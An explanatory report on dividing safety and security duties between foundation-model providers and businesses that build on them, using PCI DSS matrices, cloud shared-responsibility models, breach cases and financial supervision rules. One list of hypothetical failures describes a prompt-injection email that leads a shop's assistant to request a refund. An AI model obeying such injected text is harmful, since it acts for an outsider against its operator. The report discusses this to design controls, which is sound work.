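# Allocating safety responsibility when an application builder relies on a third-party foundation model

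## What a builder buys and what has to be allocated

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data so that others can adapt it to many tasks. Most companies that put one into a product buy access to it or download it from the company that trained it, so the product has at least two makers. If the product misleads a customer or leaks an address, someone has to work out which company should have prevented the failure and which has to answer for it. Allocating safety responsibility means deciding this in advance for each control, which is a specific measure that prevents, detects or limits a failure. Payment-card and cloud companies record these decisions in a responsibility matrix, a table that lists every control and marks whether the provider, the customer or both must meet it.

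The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) surveyed 628 organisations, 352 of them financial firms. Of these firms, 63% run internal workflows on third-party foundation models. OpenAI supplied 76% of them and Google 57%, so many firms evidently use more than one provider. The most common customer-facing use was AI-powered customer support, which 74% of firms had at pilot stage or beyond. These figures are self-reported and cover only one industry.

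Reliance on outside suppliers may also be more common where more is at stake. In a survey published in October 2026 by the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), third-party implementations made up 39% of the AI systems that firms reported but 53% of the high-materiality ones, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). The sample is small. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), most detailed findings come from 105 firms and describe those firms rather than the whole sector.

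### The parties, and a shop

The model provider trains and supplies a foundation model. The application builder makes a product on a model it did not train. The deployer puts the finished product to use, and is often the same company as the builder. Other writers divide the roles differently. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) refer to upstream and downstream developers in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) use "deployer" in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* for the company that adapts the model, which this report calls the builder.

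An online shop, for example, might want an assistant to handle its support mailbox. The shop's own engineers build the assistant, so the shop is both builder and deployer, but the model runs on the provider's servers. When a customer's email arrives, the shop's software sends it to the provider with the shop's instructions and the text of its returns policy. The model produces text, which may be a draft reply or a request, in a fixed format, to look up an order or issue a refund. If it is a request, the shop's software carries it out and passes the result back to the model, which then drafts the reply.

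The shop's software, not the model, therefore accesses the order database and the payment system. The software acts on the model's output, and the shop's engineers decide how much it will do without asking a human.

### How the model reaches the builder

The shop could have got its model in other ways. *Towards Democratized Academic LLM Hosting* (2026), which looks at how Dutch universities and research institutions run language models, distinguishes the options by who operates the service, how data and access are governed, and who manages the model over its life. It gives less weight to the form of access and the user interface. The table applies these distinctions to a commercial builder.

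| Form of supply | Who runs the model | What the builder can see | What the builder can change | What the builder can log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own API | The model provider | Its own inputs, the model's outputs, published documentation | Its instructions, the data it sends, its own software, any settings the provider exposes | Both sides of every exchange |
| Cloud platform that resells the model | Usually the platform operator | The same, with documentation from two companies | The same, and the platform's access settings | The same, and any usage records the platform offers |
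| Downloaded weights | The builder, on machines it owns or rents | The weights and whatever the provider published with them | Everything, within the licence | Everything, including the model's intermediate calculations |
| Fine-tuned version on the provider's servers | The model provider | As with the API, plus the training examples it supplied | As with the API, plus behaviour, through those examples | As with the API, plus the training set and its versions |

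An API is an interface through which one company's software sends requests to another's. Notion, for instance, builds its External Agents feature on Anthropic's Claude APIs, as Xu and colleagues report, and the code editor Cursor combines models from several providers with its own instructions and tools. A builder using an API can keep a full record of what it sent and what came back, but not of what happened in between. It learns of any filtering by the provider only as far as the provider reports it. The provider's terms determine what the provider stores of the exchange and for how long.

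Some controls on this route depend on both the provider and the builder. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of the controls that apply while a model is in use, lists what OpenAI gives its customers: roles at the organisation and project level, and a list of the internet addresses that may send requests. OpenAI provides these controls, and the shop decides who has access. If the shop gives every employee full rights, the roles protect very little, even when they work as designed.

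A cloud platform puts a third company between provider and builder. According to the same account, a customer of Google's Vertex AI can set permissions for each project and restrict which models in the catalogue its staff may use, including models that Google did not make. The builder gets these settings but is somewhat less certain what it has bought. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) used request logs and continuous measurements from the last quarter of 2025 to compare companies that host the same open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. List prices were more stable than speed, the length of text the service accepts, protocol support and error reporting. This suggests that a builder buys one host's endpoint as it stands at one time, which the model's name does not fully describe. The study covers only open-weight models, so it is weaker evidence about proprietary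 models that cloud platforms resell.

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine its output. Alibaba publishes the weights of its Qwen models, and a builder that downloads them can run them on its own machines, alter them, and keep the same version for as long as it likes. According to *Towards Democratized Academic LLM Hosting*, local hosting gives stronger control but has a higher upfront cost and a heavier burden of staffing, operations and security. A provider cannot take back weights it has released, and Barrett and colleagues point out that it will in effect be unable to shut down the systems that others build with them. A builder may also lack permission to make changes that are technically possible. *AI Exchange Platforms* (2025), a study of marketplaces for models, found commercial vendors of ready-to-use models whose licences forbade customers to alter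 or reverse-engineer them.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples from the task at hand. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes how this usually works when the model is proprietary. The builder cleans its data and uploads it, and the provider retrains the model on its own infrastructure, keeps the parameters private, and hosts the tuned model on its servers. The builder pays once for the tuning and again for each use. The builder and the provider have then both shaped the model's behaviour, but the builder cannot see the parameters, and the provider may know little about why the builder chose those examples.

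Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model and republish it, so the chain of suppliers can grow long. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) traced 109,211 models and found that 90.1% of them descend from 161 base models. Most chains had two generations or fewer, but the longest had 40. A shop that downloads a fine-tuned customer-service model may therefore depend on the company that trained the original and a stranger who modified it, without having a contract with either.

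These differences limit what each party can usefully do. Barrett and colleagues recommend that an organisation take on the risk-management tasks for which it has enough information and capability to act, or substantially more than others in the chain. By that principle, the shop should check its refund records and the provider should examine its training data, since neither can see the other's. Many tasks are harder to assign because one company has the information and the other has the means to act on it.

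### Six ways the assistant can fail

1. A wrong policy statement. The shop accepts returns for 14 days. A customer asks, and the assistant's reply gives her 30, a common figure elsewhere.
2. Leaked personal data. A customer mistypes an order number, the software fetches a stranger's order, and the reply includes the stranger's home address.
3. A refund triggered by text in an email. Someone hides a line in a message that instructs the assistant to refund the order in full, and the model's next output is a refund request. This is prompt injection: text in a model's input that makes it follow an outsider's instructions instead of its operator's.
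4. Harmful advice. A customer writes that the battery in her new torch has swollen, and the reply suggests that she charge it overnight and see.
5. Unequal treatment of customers. For the same complaint, people who write in halting English get a refund less often than people who write fluently. No single email reveals this. It shows only when someone compares many of them.
6. Changed behaviour after a model update. The assistant used to ask for a photograph before it refunded damaged goods. The provider replaces the model with a newer version and the assistant stops asking, although the shop has changed nothing.

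### Four things that "responsibility" can mean

Suppose the shop and its provider agree that the shop is "responsible for refunds". They may still have agreed on very little.

The words could mean that the shop carries out a control. For example, its software might hold any refund above €100 until an employee approves it. The shop would then write the rule, run it and staff the approvals. The party that does this work is the responsible party for that control.

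They could mean that the shop answers for the result, whoever did the work. In financial supervision, for example, the FCA published observations in October 2026 on good and poor practice with AI. According to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, it reiterated that firms using AI-supported tools remain responsible for what happens to consumers. A bank whose chatbot misleads a saver is the accountable party and has to answer to the FCA, even if another company trained the model and a third hosts it. Accountability can also exist without a regulator's rules, since the shop's head of customer service answers to her own board for bad replies even if no statute covers them.

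A legal duty is an obligation the law imposes on a party, and it can exist before anything goes wrong. According to Xu and colleagues, the EU AI Act requires suppliers of general-purpose models to produce specified documentation, some of it for authorities and for the firms that build on the models. A provider under that duty breaches it by failing to supply the documents, even if every assistant built on its model behaves as it should.

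The last responsibility to allocate is paying for the harm. If the assistant refunds €400 to a fraudster, the shop bears the loss immediately. Its insurer may cover it later, even though the insurer ran no controls and made no promises to customers. Whether the provider pays anything depends on the contract and its governing law.

The four can fall to four different parties, and people can easily agree on one and assume the rest are settled. A Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey on accountability for AI suggests how far apart people start. Regulators most often placed primary responsibility on the regulated financial institution, but only 38% of them did so, compared with 18% of financial firms and 16% of AI vendors. Firms and vendors most often preferred to decide case by case, while 24% of vendors and 9% of regulators favored shared accountability. Some of this disagreement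 is self-interest, but some may come from the word "responsibility" itself, since a vendor can accept that it must run a filter and still deny that it answers to the bank's customers.

### Security and safety

Security means preventing people from reading, altering or disabling what they have no right to. Safety means that the system does no harm, whether or not anyone attacks it. Barrett and colleagues list the two separately among the characteristics of trustworthy AI systems, grouping safety with reliability and robustness, and security with resilience.

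The distinction matters for allocation because the best-known schemes for dividing work between a provider and its customer come from security. Microsoft's guidance on shared responsibility for AI distinguishes the platform that runs the model, the application that uses it, and the way people use the application. It generally assigns the security responsibilities in each layer to whoever performs the tasks there. That rule is sensible, but only one of the shop's six failures, the refund triggered by an email, requires an attacker. The data leak could be caused by a thief or by a typing error. The other four, such as a customer charging a swollen battery, involve no break-in or weak password, and they could happen even if each company had met every security control on its list.

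A security scheme can also miss these cases because recognising them takes knowledge of the business. An intrusion, such as someone reading a file without permission, is usually recognisable without it. The reply "thirty days" is wrong only because this shop allows fourteen. A provider can guard its servers without knowing any customer's returns policy, but it needs the shop's policy to check that reply. The shop knows its policy but cannot look inside the model to find out why the reply was wrong.

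Safety and security overlap. Microsoft treats filters against hateful output as part of securing the platform, although a model can produce such output without being attacked. Some security measures limit accidents as well as attacks. The €100 threshold, for example, stops a large refund whether a fraudster planted the instruction or the model misread an honest complaint, but it does not prevent the promise of thirty days.

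## The responsibility matrix in payment-card and cloud security

The shop whose assistant answers customer email also takes card payments, which fall under a much older scheme for dividing duties. Every company that stores, processes or transmits card data, or could affect its security, has to meet the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). The PCI Security Standards Council, founded in 2006 by five card companies including Visa and MasterCard, maintains the standard, while the card brands and the acquirers, the banks that handle merchants' card payments, enforce it. Version 4.0.1 groups its requirements under twelve headings, from firewalls to staff policy. A merchant can hire third-party service providers to meet many of them.

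### What each side has to write down

Requirement 12.8 applies to the merchant. Under 12.8.1, the merchant must keep a list of every provider with which it shares account data or which could affect the security of that data, and describe what each one does. This includes companies that never handle card numbers. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Third-Party Security Assurance* (2016) gives as examples firms that manage firewalls or write web applications, and cleaning contractors, who may come near the machines.

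Under Requirement 12.8.2, the merchant must have a written agreement with each provider in which the provider acknowledges responsibility for the security of the account data it handles for the merchant, and of the merchant's card data to the extent that its service could affect that data. The parties may choose their own wording. According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Self-Assessment Questionnaire D for Service Providers and Attestation of Compliance* (2025), a certificate of compliance, a statement on the provider's website or a responsibility matrix does not count as the acknowledgement if it is outside the agreement. A matrix on its own records who does the work but does not commit the provider to doing it.

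Under 12.8.5, the merchant must keep a record of which requirements each provider manages, which it manages itself, and which they share. Davis Wright Tremaine (2014), a law firm, quoted the Council's purpose in a note to corporate legal departments: a company should understand which requirements its providers "have agreed to meet". The Council does not prescribe a format, and a matrix is one way to keep the record. Item 12.8.3 requires the merchant to vet a provider before hiring it, and 12.8.4 requires it to check the provider's compliance status every year.

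Requirement 12.9 obliges the provider to supply much the same documents that its customers must collect. Under 12.9.1, it must give customers the acknowledgement that 12.8.2 tells them to obtain. Under 12.9.2, it must supply its compliance status and a statement of who is responsible for what, but only when a customer asks, so a shop that never asks may receive neither.

### How the duties arrived

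The Council developed this approach over about a decade. Version 3.0, which the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI Council Publishes PCI DSS and PA-DSS Version 3.0* (2013) announced in November 2013, introduced requirements 12.8.5 and 12.9. It took effect in January 2014, though the provider's written acknowledgement remained a best practice until July 2015. Davis Wright Tremaine advised legal departments to find out how their existing contracts divided the work, which suggests that many companies had not previously needed to know.

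The Council published guidance with a sample matrix in August 2014 and expanded it in March 2016, drawing on a working group about shared responsibilities. Merchants had to keep a record of the split, but the standard still did not require providers to help write it. Version 4.0 added that obligation in 2022 as requirement 12.9.2. According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v3.2.1 to v4.0 Summary of Changes* (2022), 12.9.2 applied at once, whereas companies had until March 2025 to meet many of the other additions. Version 4.0 also made explicit that the merchant's record had to include shared requirements.

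PCI DSS version 4.0 left unclear how much documentation was required from providers whose work has little bearing on card data. According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Summary of Changes from PCI DSS Version 4.0 to 4.0.1* (2024), a provider must document how responsibilities are split with the customer only if its service meets a requirement on the customer's behalf or can affect the security of the customer's card data. Any provider must still report its compliance status on request.

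The Council has since begun work on the next version of PCI DSS, asking for comments on version 4.0.1 in mid-2026. It has also released a supplement, *Understanding PCI DSS Service Providers*. *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Understanding PCI DSS Third-Party Service Providers* (Malone, 2026) describes the supplement as an aid to merchants, providers, assessors and acquirers.

### The sample matrix, filled in

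The Council's sample matrix has a row for each requirement. Three tick-boxes show whether the provider, the customer or both are responsible for it. Three more columns are for describing the customer's part, the provider's part, and how and when the provider will give the customer evidence. The Council left every cell blank and made the form optional.

Suppose the shop's checkout page displays a payment company's hosted form inside a frame. The customer types her card number into the frame, and her browser sends it straight to the payment company, so the shop's servers never receive it. The table paraphrases two rows of the sample, adds one from the current standard, and fills them in for this arrangement. The entries are illustrative, and real companies might agree on others.

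| Requirement | Who meets it | The shop's part | The payment company's part | Evidence for the shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a current diagram of how card data flows (1.1.3 in the sample, now 1.2.4) | Shared | Draws the route from its checkout page to the frame, and any other route, such as telephone orders | Draws the route from the frame through its own systems to the banks | A summary diagram every year and after any major change |
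| Review firewall rules at least every six months (1.1.7 in the sample, now 1.2.7) | Provider only | None, as long as no card data enters its network | Reviews the rules on every system that receives card data | The dates of the last two reviews, every year |
| Authorise, justify and protect from tampering every script on a payment page (6.4.3) | Shared | Covers the scripts on its own checkout page, including advertising and analytics tags | Covers the scripts inside the frame | Proof that the frame meets the requirement, every year |

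The script row shows why the wider columns are needed. A checkout page may load scripts, which are code that runs in the customer's browser, from several outside companies. A thief who alters one of these scripts can place a fake form over the real frame and collect card numbers, even though the payment company's own systems are intact. If the row were marked only "shared", each company could assume that the other was watching the page. Merchants found the requirement confusing in version 4.0. Under the notes added in 4.0.1, the merchant is responsible for scripts on its own page and the payment company for scripts in the frame.

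In early 2025 the Council again changed the division of responsibility for the smallest merchants. It removed the script requirement from the shortest self-assessment form, which merchants use when they outsource all handling of card data. Those merchants must instead confirm that their site is not open to script attacks that could affect its payment system, but they can choose how to check this.

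The PCI Security Standards Council suggests that the parties also use the matrix to record matters beyond the usual security measures, including who notifies whom, whose policy prevails when two conflict, who destroys old data and who gives investigators access after a breach. It also suggests a chart showing who is responsible and accountable for particular tasks, and who is consulted and informed about them. The sample matrix has no column for accountability because the Council's rules already determine who is accountable.

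### Providers behind providers

The payment company may rent servers from a cloud company with which the merchant has no contract. The Council calls such a supplier a nested or chained provider. The merchant's duty to monitor compliance covers only the providers it hires directly. But the requirements in 12.8 appear in the providers' questionnaire as well as the merchants', so the payment company must list its cloud host, obtain an acknowledgement from it and record how responsibilities are split between them. In WithPCI, an unofficial guide to the standard, the primary provider also manages and monitors any secondary ones.

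Each company in the chain has a contract with the next, which spares the shop from auditing companies it has never heard of. But the shop learns about the cloud host only through the payment company, and a change of host could alter the shop's exposure without anyone telling it. The Council's guidance suggests contract terms to deal with this, such as a list of nested providers at the outset, notice of new ones, limits on where they may operate, and an agreed division of liability for what they do. A small merchant on a payment company's standard terms is unlikely to obtain all of them.

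### The customer keeps ultimate responsibility

The merchant remains responsible for its own compliance however the parties fill in the matrix, and hiring a compliant provider does not make the merchant compliant. According to a note on the first page of the Council's guidance, ultimate responsibility "resides with the entity", meaning the customer, regardless of how the two have allocated the work.

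The PCI Security Standards Council's FAQ *How is an entity's PCI DSS compliance impacted* explains that a merchant can satisfy requirement 12.8 with a provider that nobody has validated as compliant, because 12.8 only requires the merchant to manage and monitor the provider. But if the provider performs a requirement on the merchant's behalf and cannot show that it does so, the merchant fails that requirement. In the Council's example, a merchant hires another company to run its network security controls. If that company produces no evidence for the firewall requirements, the merchant's assessor has to treat them as not in place.

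There are good reasons to keep the merchant responsible for work it outsources. The merchant decides what to outsource and to whom, and only the merchant can see all its providers. If the payment company and the web host each think the other checks the scripts, only the merchant's records will show that neither does. If responsibility passed to the provider, a merchant could shed its obligations by hiring the cheapest firm willing to accept them. Keeping the merchant responsible also gives the acquirer, which may never have dealt with the web host, a single company to contact.

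The objection is that the merchant answers for things it cannot see or change. The Council acknowledges much of this limitation in its guidance. It warns that a provider may decline to hand over confidential evidence, and advises the merchant to document its requests, ask for an explanation, seek help from the provider's bank and perhaps go to the card brands. If all that fails, the merchant notes in its assessment report that it could not verify the service. These steps may work for a large retailer, but the shop has little leverage over a payment company except leaving, and the next company may offer the same terms. Economists who study accident law would add that a duty does most good when it falls on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, which for a flaw inside the payment frame is plainly the payment company.

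Part of this disagreement disappears once compliance is separated from payment for harm. The rule settles who answers to the acquirer and the card brands, but leaves the cost of a breach to the contract. The Council advises the parties to agree beforehand who will pay to notify customers and hire forensic investigators. The rule also does not excuse the provider, which has acknowledged its own responsibility in writing under 12.8.2. The shop may therefore have to answer to its bank and still recover its losses from the payment company, if its contract allows.

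The remaining objection is that ultimate responsibility puts the most pressure on the merchant, who knows the least about the provider's systems. It covers gaps well, because any unassigned task falls to the merchant, but the merchant's lack of information makes it less effective at preventing failures. Requirement 12.9.2 helps by obliging the provider to disclose how responsibilities are split, which tells the merchant what the provider has undertaken to do, though not how well the provider does it.

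### How the line moves in cloud services

Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft publish their own division of duties, usually called the shared responsibility model. In Amazon's version, Amazon is responsible for security "of" the cloud and the customer for security "in" the cloud. The boundary depends on what the customer rents. With infrastructure as a service, the customer rents bare virtual machines. With platform as a service, the provider also runs the operating system and the customer adds its application. With software as a service, the customer uses a finished program.

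| Task | Infrastructure | Platform | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard buildings and hardware | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Patch the operating system | Customer | Provider | Provider |
| Secure the application | Customer | Shared | Provider |
| Set network rules | Customer | Shared | Provider |
| Decide who has an account and what it may do | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Decide which data to store | Customer | Customer | Customer |

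The provider's share of responsibility grows from left to right, but the last two rows are the same in every column because a provider cannot know that an employee left on Friday or that a spreadsheet contains medical records. The table is coarser than a PCI matrix, since one cell can cover dozens of settings and a single customer may use all three kinds of service.

The US government requires a more detailed division of responsibility. FedRAMP, its programme for authorising cloud services for federal use, starts from a catalogue of security controls published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Under the established Revision 5 route, a provider seeking moderate-level authorisation must account for 323 controls and state in its security plan where each one originates. The provider operates some controls itself and inherits others from a service that is already authorised,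 as when a software company runs on Amazon's government cloud and relies on Amazon's physical security. It shares other controls with the agency that will use the service, and leaves some entirely to the agency.

FedRAMP's template distinguishes between what the agency must configure in the provider's product, such as a rule on which internet addresses can connect, and what it must supply itself, such as its own sign-in system. The distinction is useful because an agency that misses a setting may still believe it has the control, since the feature is in the product.

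A separate customer responsibility matrix then lists everything the agency must do. The provider must write this document to be authorised, whereas a merchant under PCI DSS keeps its own record and asks the provider to contribute. Final accountability is much the same under both schemes. An agency official signs the authorisation to operate and so accepts the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after every assigned control has been carried out. In 2025, FedRAMP began building a more automated route to authorisation, called 20x.

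### Capital One, 2019

Capital One, a US bank, ran much of its computing on Amazon Web Services, whose shared responsibility model was public and well known. In March 2019 an intruder copied records on about 106 million people who held or had applied for its credit cards, roughly 100 million in the United States and 6 million in Canada. The records included some 140,000 US Social Security numbers. Capital One discovered the breach in July, after a tip from an outsider.

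Capital One had misconfigured a firewall in front of a web application, and the intruder got it to forward a request to Amazon's internal metadata service. That service gives software on a rented machine the temporary credentials it needs to use other Amazon services. The credentials the intruder received belonged to a role with permission to list and read the bank's storage, so the intruder could use them to copy the files.

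Capital One, as the customer, was responsible for both the firewall settings and the role's permissions. Amazon said so and maintained that its service had worked as designed. In August 2020 the bank's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, fined Capital One $80 million, finding that the bank had not properly assessed the risks before moving to the public cloud and had been slow to correct the weaknesses. The written division of responsibility helped in one respect, by leaving little doubt about whose controls had failed.

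It was less successful at showing who could have stopped the attack. In October 2019, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Ron Wyden asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Amazon, arguing that its competitors already protected their metadata services against relayed requests of this kind. A month later, Amazon introduced a second version of its service, which required software to first obtain a session token through a type of request that a tricked firewall usually cannot send. But customers had to turn this protection on, and the old version kept working. Amazon announced only in 2023 that newly released machine types would use the safer version by default.

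Each control had been assigned correctly, and Capital One was responsible for the settings. Amazon could make a wrong setting much less dangerous for every customer at once, but the shared responsibility model gave it no duty to do so.

### Snowflake's customers, 2024

Companies use Snowflake to store and analyse large amounts of data. In the spring of 2024, intruders signed in to the accounts of many Snowflake customers, copied their data and tried to extort them. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, investigated alongside Snowflake and helped notify about 165 organisations that they might be affected. The victims included Ticketmaster and AT&T. The intruders took copies of AT&T's call and text records for nearly all its mobile customers, covering about six months of 2022.

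Mandiant found no sign that the intruders had broken into Snowflake's own systems. They used valid usernames and passwords that malware had collected from the computers of customers' staff and contractors, in some cases as early as 2020. The accounts did not have multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. Some of the stolen passwords still worked years later, and the customers had not restricted sign-in to trusted network addresses. Any one of these controls would probably have stopped the intruders, and customers were responsible for all of them.

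Snowflake's service is near the right-hand end of the cloud table, where the customer has the fewest duties, yet the customers failed at one of those few. The case is therefore weaker support than it first appears for the idea that a written split protects people, because even a short list of duties did not ensure that customers performed them all. Two well-known breaches also cannot show how often a matrix prevents one, because companies that read their row and acted on it do not make the news.

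Snowflake's response resembled Amazon's but went further. In July 2024 it let administrators require multi-factor authentication for all their users. From October it made this the default for people signing in to newly created accounts, and in December it announced a plan to end password-only sign-in, with a target of November 2025. These changes were turning a "customer only" row of the sample matrix into a shared one. The customer would still decide who had an account, but the provider would block anyone trying to sign in with only a password.

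## Due diligence: the evidence a customer must get from its provider

A responsibility matrix might record that the payment company reviews its firewall rules twice a year. The shop finds out whether it does through due diligence, the checks a customer makes on a provider before engaging it and throughout the relationship. A shop may have a complete matrix but no evidence that anyone follows it, or a current certificate that covers a service it does not use.

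### What a merchant has to check

Requirement 12.8.3 of *PCI DSS v4.0.1*, the June 2024 version of the payment-card security standard, requires a merchant to have an established process for engaging providers, including due diligence before signing. The aim is to judge whether a provider has the capability, intent and resources to protect card data. The PCI Security Standards Council leaves the details to the merchant, but suggests asking how the provider handles incidents and notifies customers of breaches, how it divides PCI duties with them, and what evidence of compliance it can show.

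The PCI Security Standards Council's 2016 guidance describes a fuller procedure. The shop would first work out what the payment company's service touches and which other companies help supply it. It would ask its acquirer about the payment company, since acquirers sometimes bar providers they consider risky, and then request the company's compliance documents. The Council also suggests reviewing the company's finances, lawsuits, insurance and past breaches. Finally, the shop would record which services the documents cover and when they expire.

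After signing, the merchant must check each provider's compliance status at least once every 12 months (Requirement 12.8.4). If a provider sells several services, the Council advises checking the ones the merchant buys. Some card brands publish lists of compliant providers. A listing can be enough for the annual check if it clearly covers the right service, but not when the provider meets a requirement on the merchant's behalf, because the list does not show which requirements an assessor examined.

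### The Attestation of Compliance

An attestation is a formal statement, often by an independent assessor, that a company met stated requirements. In the payment card industry, the usual one is the Attestation of Compliance, a signed form that summarises a longer assessment. A provider that has one is expected to give it to customers on request.

This form can come from a full assessment or a self-assessment. In a full assessment, an outside assessor or a specially trained employee examines the provider's systems and writes a detailed Report on Compliance. Some providers may instead assess themselves with a PCI Security Standards Council questionnaire, which also includes an attestation. Two providers can therefore hold documents with the same name after very different amounts of scrutiny. A merchant that must undergo a full on-site assessment may still rely on a provider's self-assessment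 if the card brands' rules allow it.

The shop has to read past the front page of the provider's attestation. The form lists the services the assessor examined. A company could hold a valid attestation for web hosting even though nobody had assessed its payment product. The form also shows which requirements the assessor left untested. If the assessment did not cover something the shop relies on, the shop may have to include that part of the provider's work in its own assessment.

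A provider may send the wrong kind of attestation, such as the short form meant for merchants that outsource their card handling. The PCI Security Standards Council's *How are third-party service providers (TPSPs) expected to demonstrate PCI DSS compliance* does not accept this as sufficient evidence. The form covers how a company takes its own customers' cards, so it reveals little about the service the company sells to other merchants.

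A provider without an attestation must give each merchant specific evidence for every requirement it meets, such as network diagrams, software patch records and vulnerability scan results, so that the merchant or its assessor can confirm the result. Alternatively, the provider can undergo an assessment whenever merchants ask, or take part in each merchant's own. Either way, the merchant takes on some of the checking, which may delay its own validation.

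Even a cooperative provider may black out confidential parts of the Report on Compliance, show them in a remote session, or offer a letter from its assessor instead. The merchant then has to trust the assessor for anything it wasn't shown.

### SOC 2 reports

The company that runs the shop's mailbox or supplies its language model may never handle a card number, so its customers are more likely to receive a SOC 2 report, which the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants designed for service companies. The provider's management describes its system and asserts that its controls meet the Institute's criteria. An independent accounting firm, which the provider hires and pays, tests the controls and writes an opinion.

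Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the provider can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity. The provider also designs its own controls to meet the criteria, whereas the PCI Security Standards Council writes the requirements for PCI DSS. Two SOC 2 reports can therefore both contain a clean opinion even though the auditors tested different things.

Reports also differ in the period they cover. A Type 1 report gives an opinion on the design of the controls at a single date. A Type 2 report covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months, and lists the auditor's tests and any exceptions. Both describe the past, so a customer that signs in March may be reading about the year that ended in September. Providers often write a "bridge letter" stating that nothing important has changed since then, but the auditor does not test it.

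The report usually lists complementary user entity controls, which are things the customer must do for the provider's controls to work. The entries below are typical, but each provider writes its own.

| The provider's control | What the customer must do | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Only people with an active account can sign in | Close accounts when employees leave | A former employee can still read the mailbox |
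| Each request must carry a secret key | Keep the key out of published code | A stranger can send requests as the customer |
| The service records every sign-in | Review the records | An intrusion goes unnoticed |
| The provider reports incidents to a named contact | Keep the contact up to date | The warning goes to an abandoned address |

The auditor assumes that customers do these things and does not check. In 2024, for example, a report could accurately describe working controls at Snowflake and still give no protection to a customer whose accounts attackers entered with stolen staff passwords. The list resembles the customer's column of a responsibility matrix, but it sits inside a long audit report that a busy buyer may file after checking only the opinion.

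A SOC 2 report may also leave out suppliers' controls. If the mailbox company runs on Amazon's servers, its auditor can exclude Amazon's controls and state which of them the mailbox company relies on. The shop must then either get Amazon's report too or trust that the mailbox company read it.

### Financial supervision: the EU writes audit rights into the contract

PCI DSS and SOC 2 produce evidence about controls, but neither gives a customer much power over a provider that will not cooperate. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) goes further by fixing much of what a customer's contracts with technology providers must contain. It has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms and most other regulated financial companies, which remain fully responsible when they buy technology services from others.

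Every such contract must state where the provider will process data, what level of service it will deliver, how it will help after an incident and when the bank may end the contract. Stricter terms apply if the service supports a critical or important function. The provider must then let the bank, its auditors and its supervisors inspect and audit it, and must keep the service running for a transition period after the contract ends. The bank must also have a tested plan for moving to another provider or bringing the work in-house.

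Banks may share the cost of an audit or use certificates and other auditors' reports. But a 2024 European Commission regulation bars them from relying on such documents alone over time for critical functions, so a bank must at some point ask whether its certificates are enough.

DORA also lets supervisors directly oversee the providers that much of the sector depends on. In November 2025 the European supervisory authorities named 19 critical providers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. None of the 19 mainly sells foundation models, although Google and Microsoft sell access to such models through their clouds. The authorities can request information, inspect the provider and recommend changes. If a provider obstructs them, they can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover per day for up to six months. As a last resort, a national supervisor can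 order banks to stop using the service.

### US guidance relies on the bank's judgement

US bank supervisors cover similar ground in guidance, which does not bind banks as a law would. The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued the current text in June 2023. It covers planning, due diligence, contract negotiation, monitoring and termination, according to Reg Report's *Guidance for risk management in third party relationships issued by agencies* (2023). Michelle Bowman, a Federal Reserve governor, did not support it and pointed to the implementation aids that had accompanied the Fed's earlier guidance.

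In September 2026, the agencies and the credit union regulator proposed replacing the 2023 guidance. According to Mondaq's *US Federal Banking Agencies Propose Revised Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), they thought the guidance's detailed examples had become "de facto checklists" that banks followed instead of judging how much harm a particular provider could do. Under the proposal, banks would base the depth of their checks on the size and likelihood of the possible harm.

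The proposal also treats accepting residual risk as a separate part of the process. According to National Law Review's *Proposed Interagency Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), the agencies expect some risk to remain, including where a bank lacks the leverage to negotiate better terms, and find this acceptable if it fits the bank's risk appetite. DORA gives a bank a legal basis for demanding an audit, while the US proposal would let a bank that fails to get one record why and proceed. Banks would still be liable for what their providers do when performing regulated banking activities, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

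The proposal is not yet in force. The agencies extended the comment period to 16 December 2026 (Newsroom America, *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance*, 2026) and plan to rescind the 2023 text only when they finalise its replacement.

US supervisors have meanwhile become tougher on core processors, the companies that run banks' main account systems. A small bank cannot easily avoid or replace them. In a separate statement in September, the Fed, the OCC and the FDIC explained how they would weigh these companies' transparency, contracts and investment in technology when deciding how closely to examine them. The agencies will look for unsupported exit fees and limits on connecting to other vendors. The approach partly resembles the European one but covers a much narrower set of companies.

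### Models bought from a vendor

Checking a provider's security does not show whether its product gives good answers. US banks have worked on this problem longer than most, because they have long bought statistical models to score borrowers and detect fraud. Under SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance that shaped their practice, a bank was to require evidence of how the vendor had developed the model, test results, and a clear account of the model's limits.

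On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, which it issued jointly with the OCC and the FDIC, and the OCC rescinded its own version of the 2011 text. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for failing to follow it, but they can still act on unsafe practices or violations of law.

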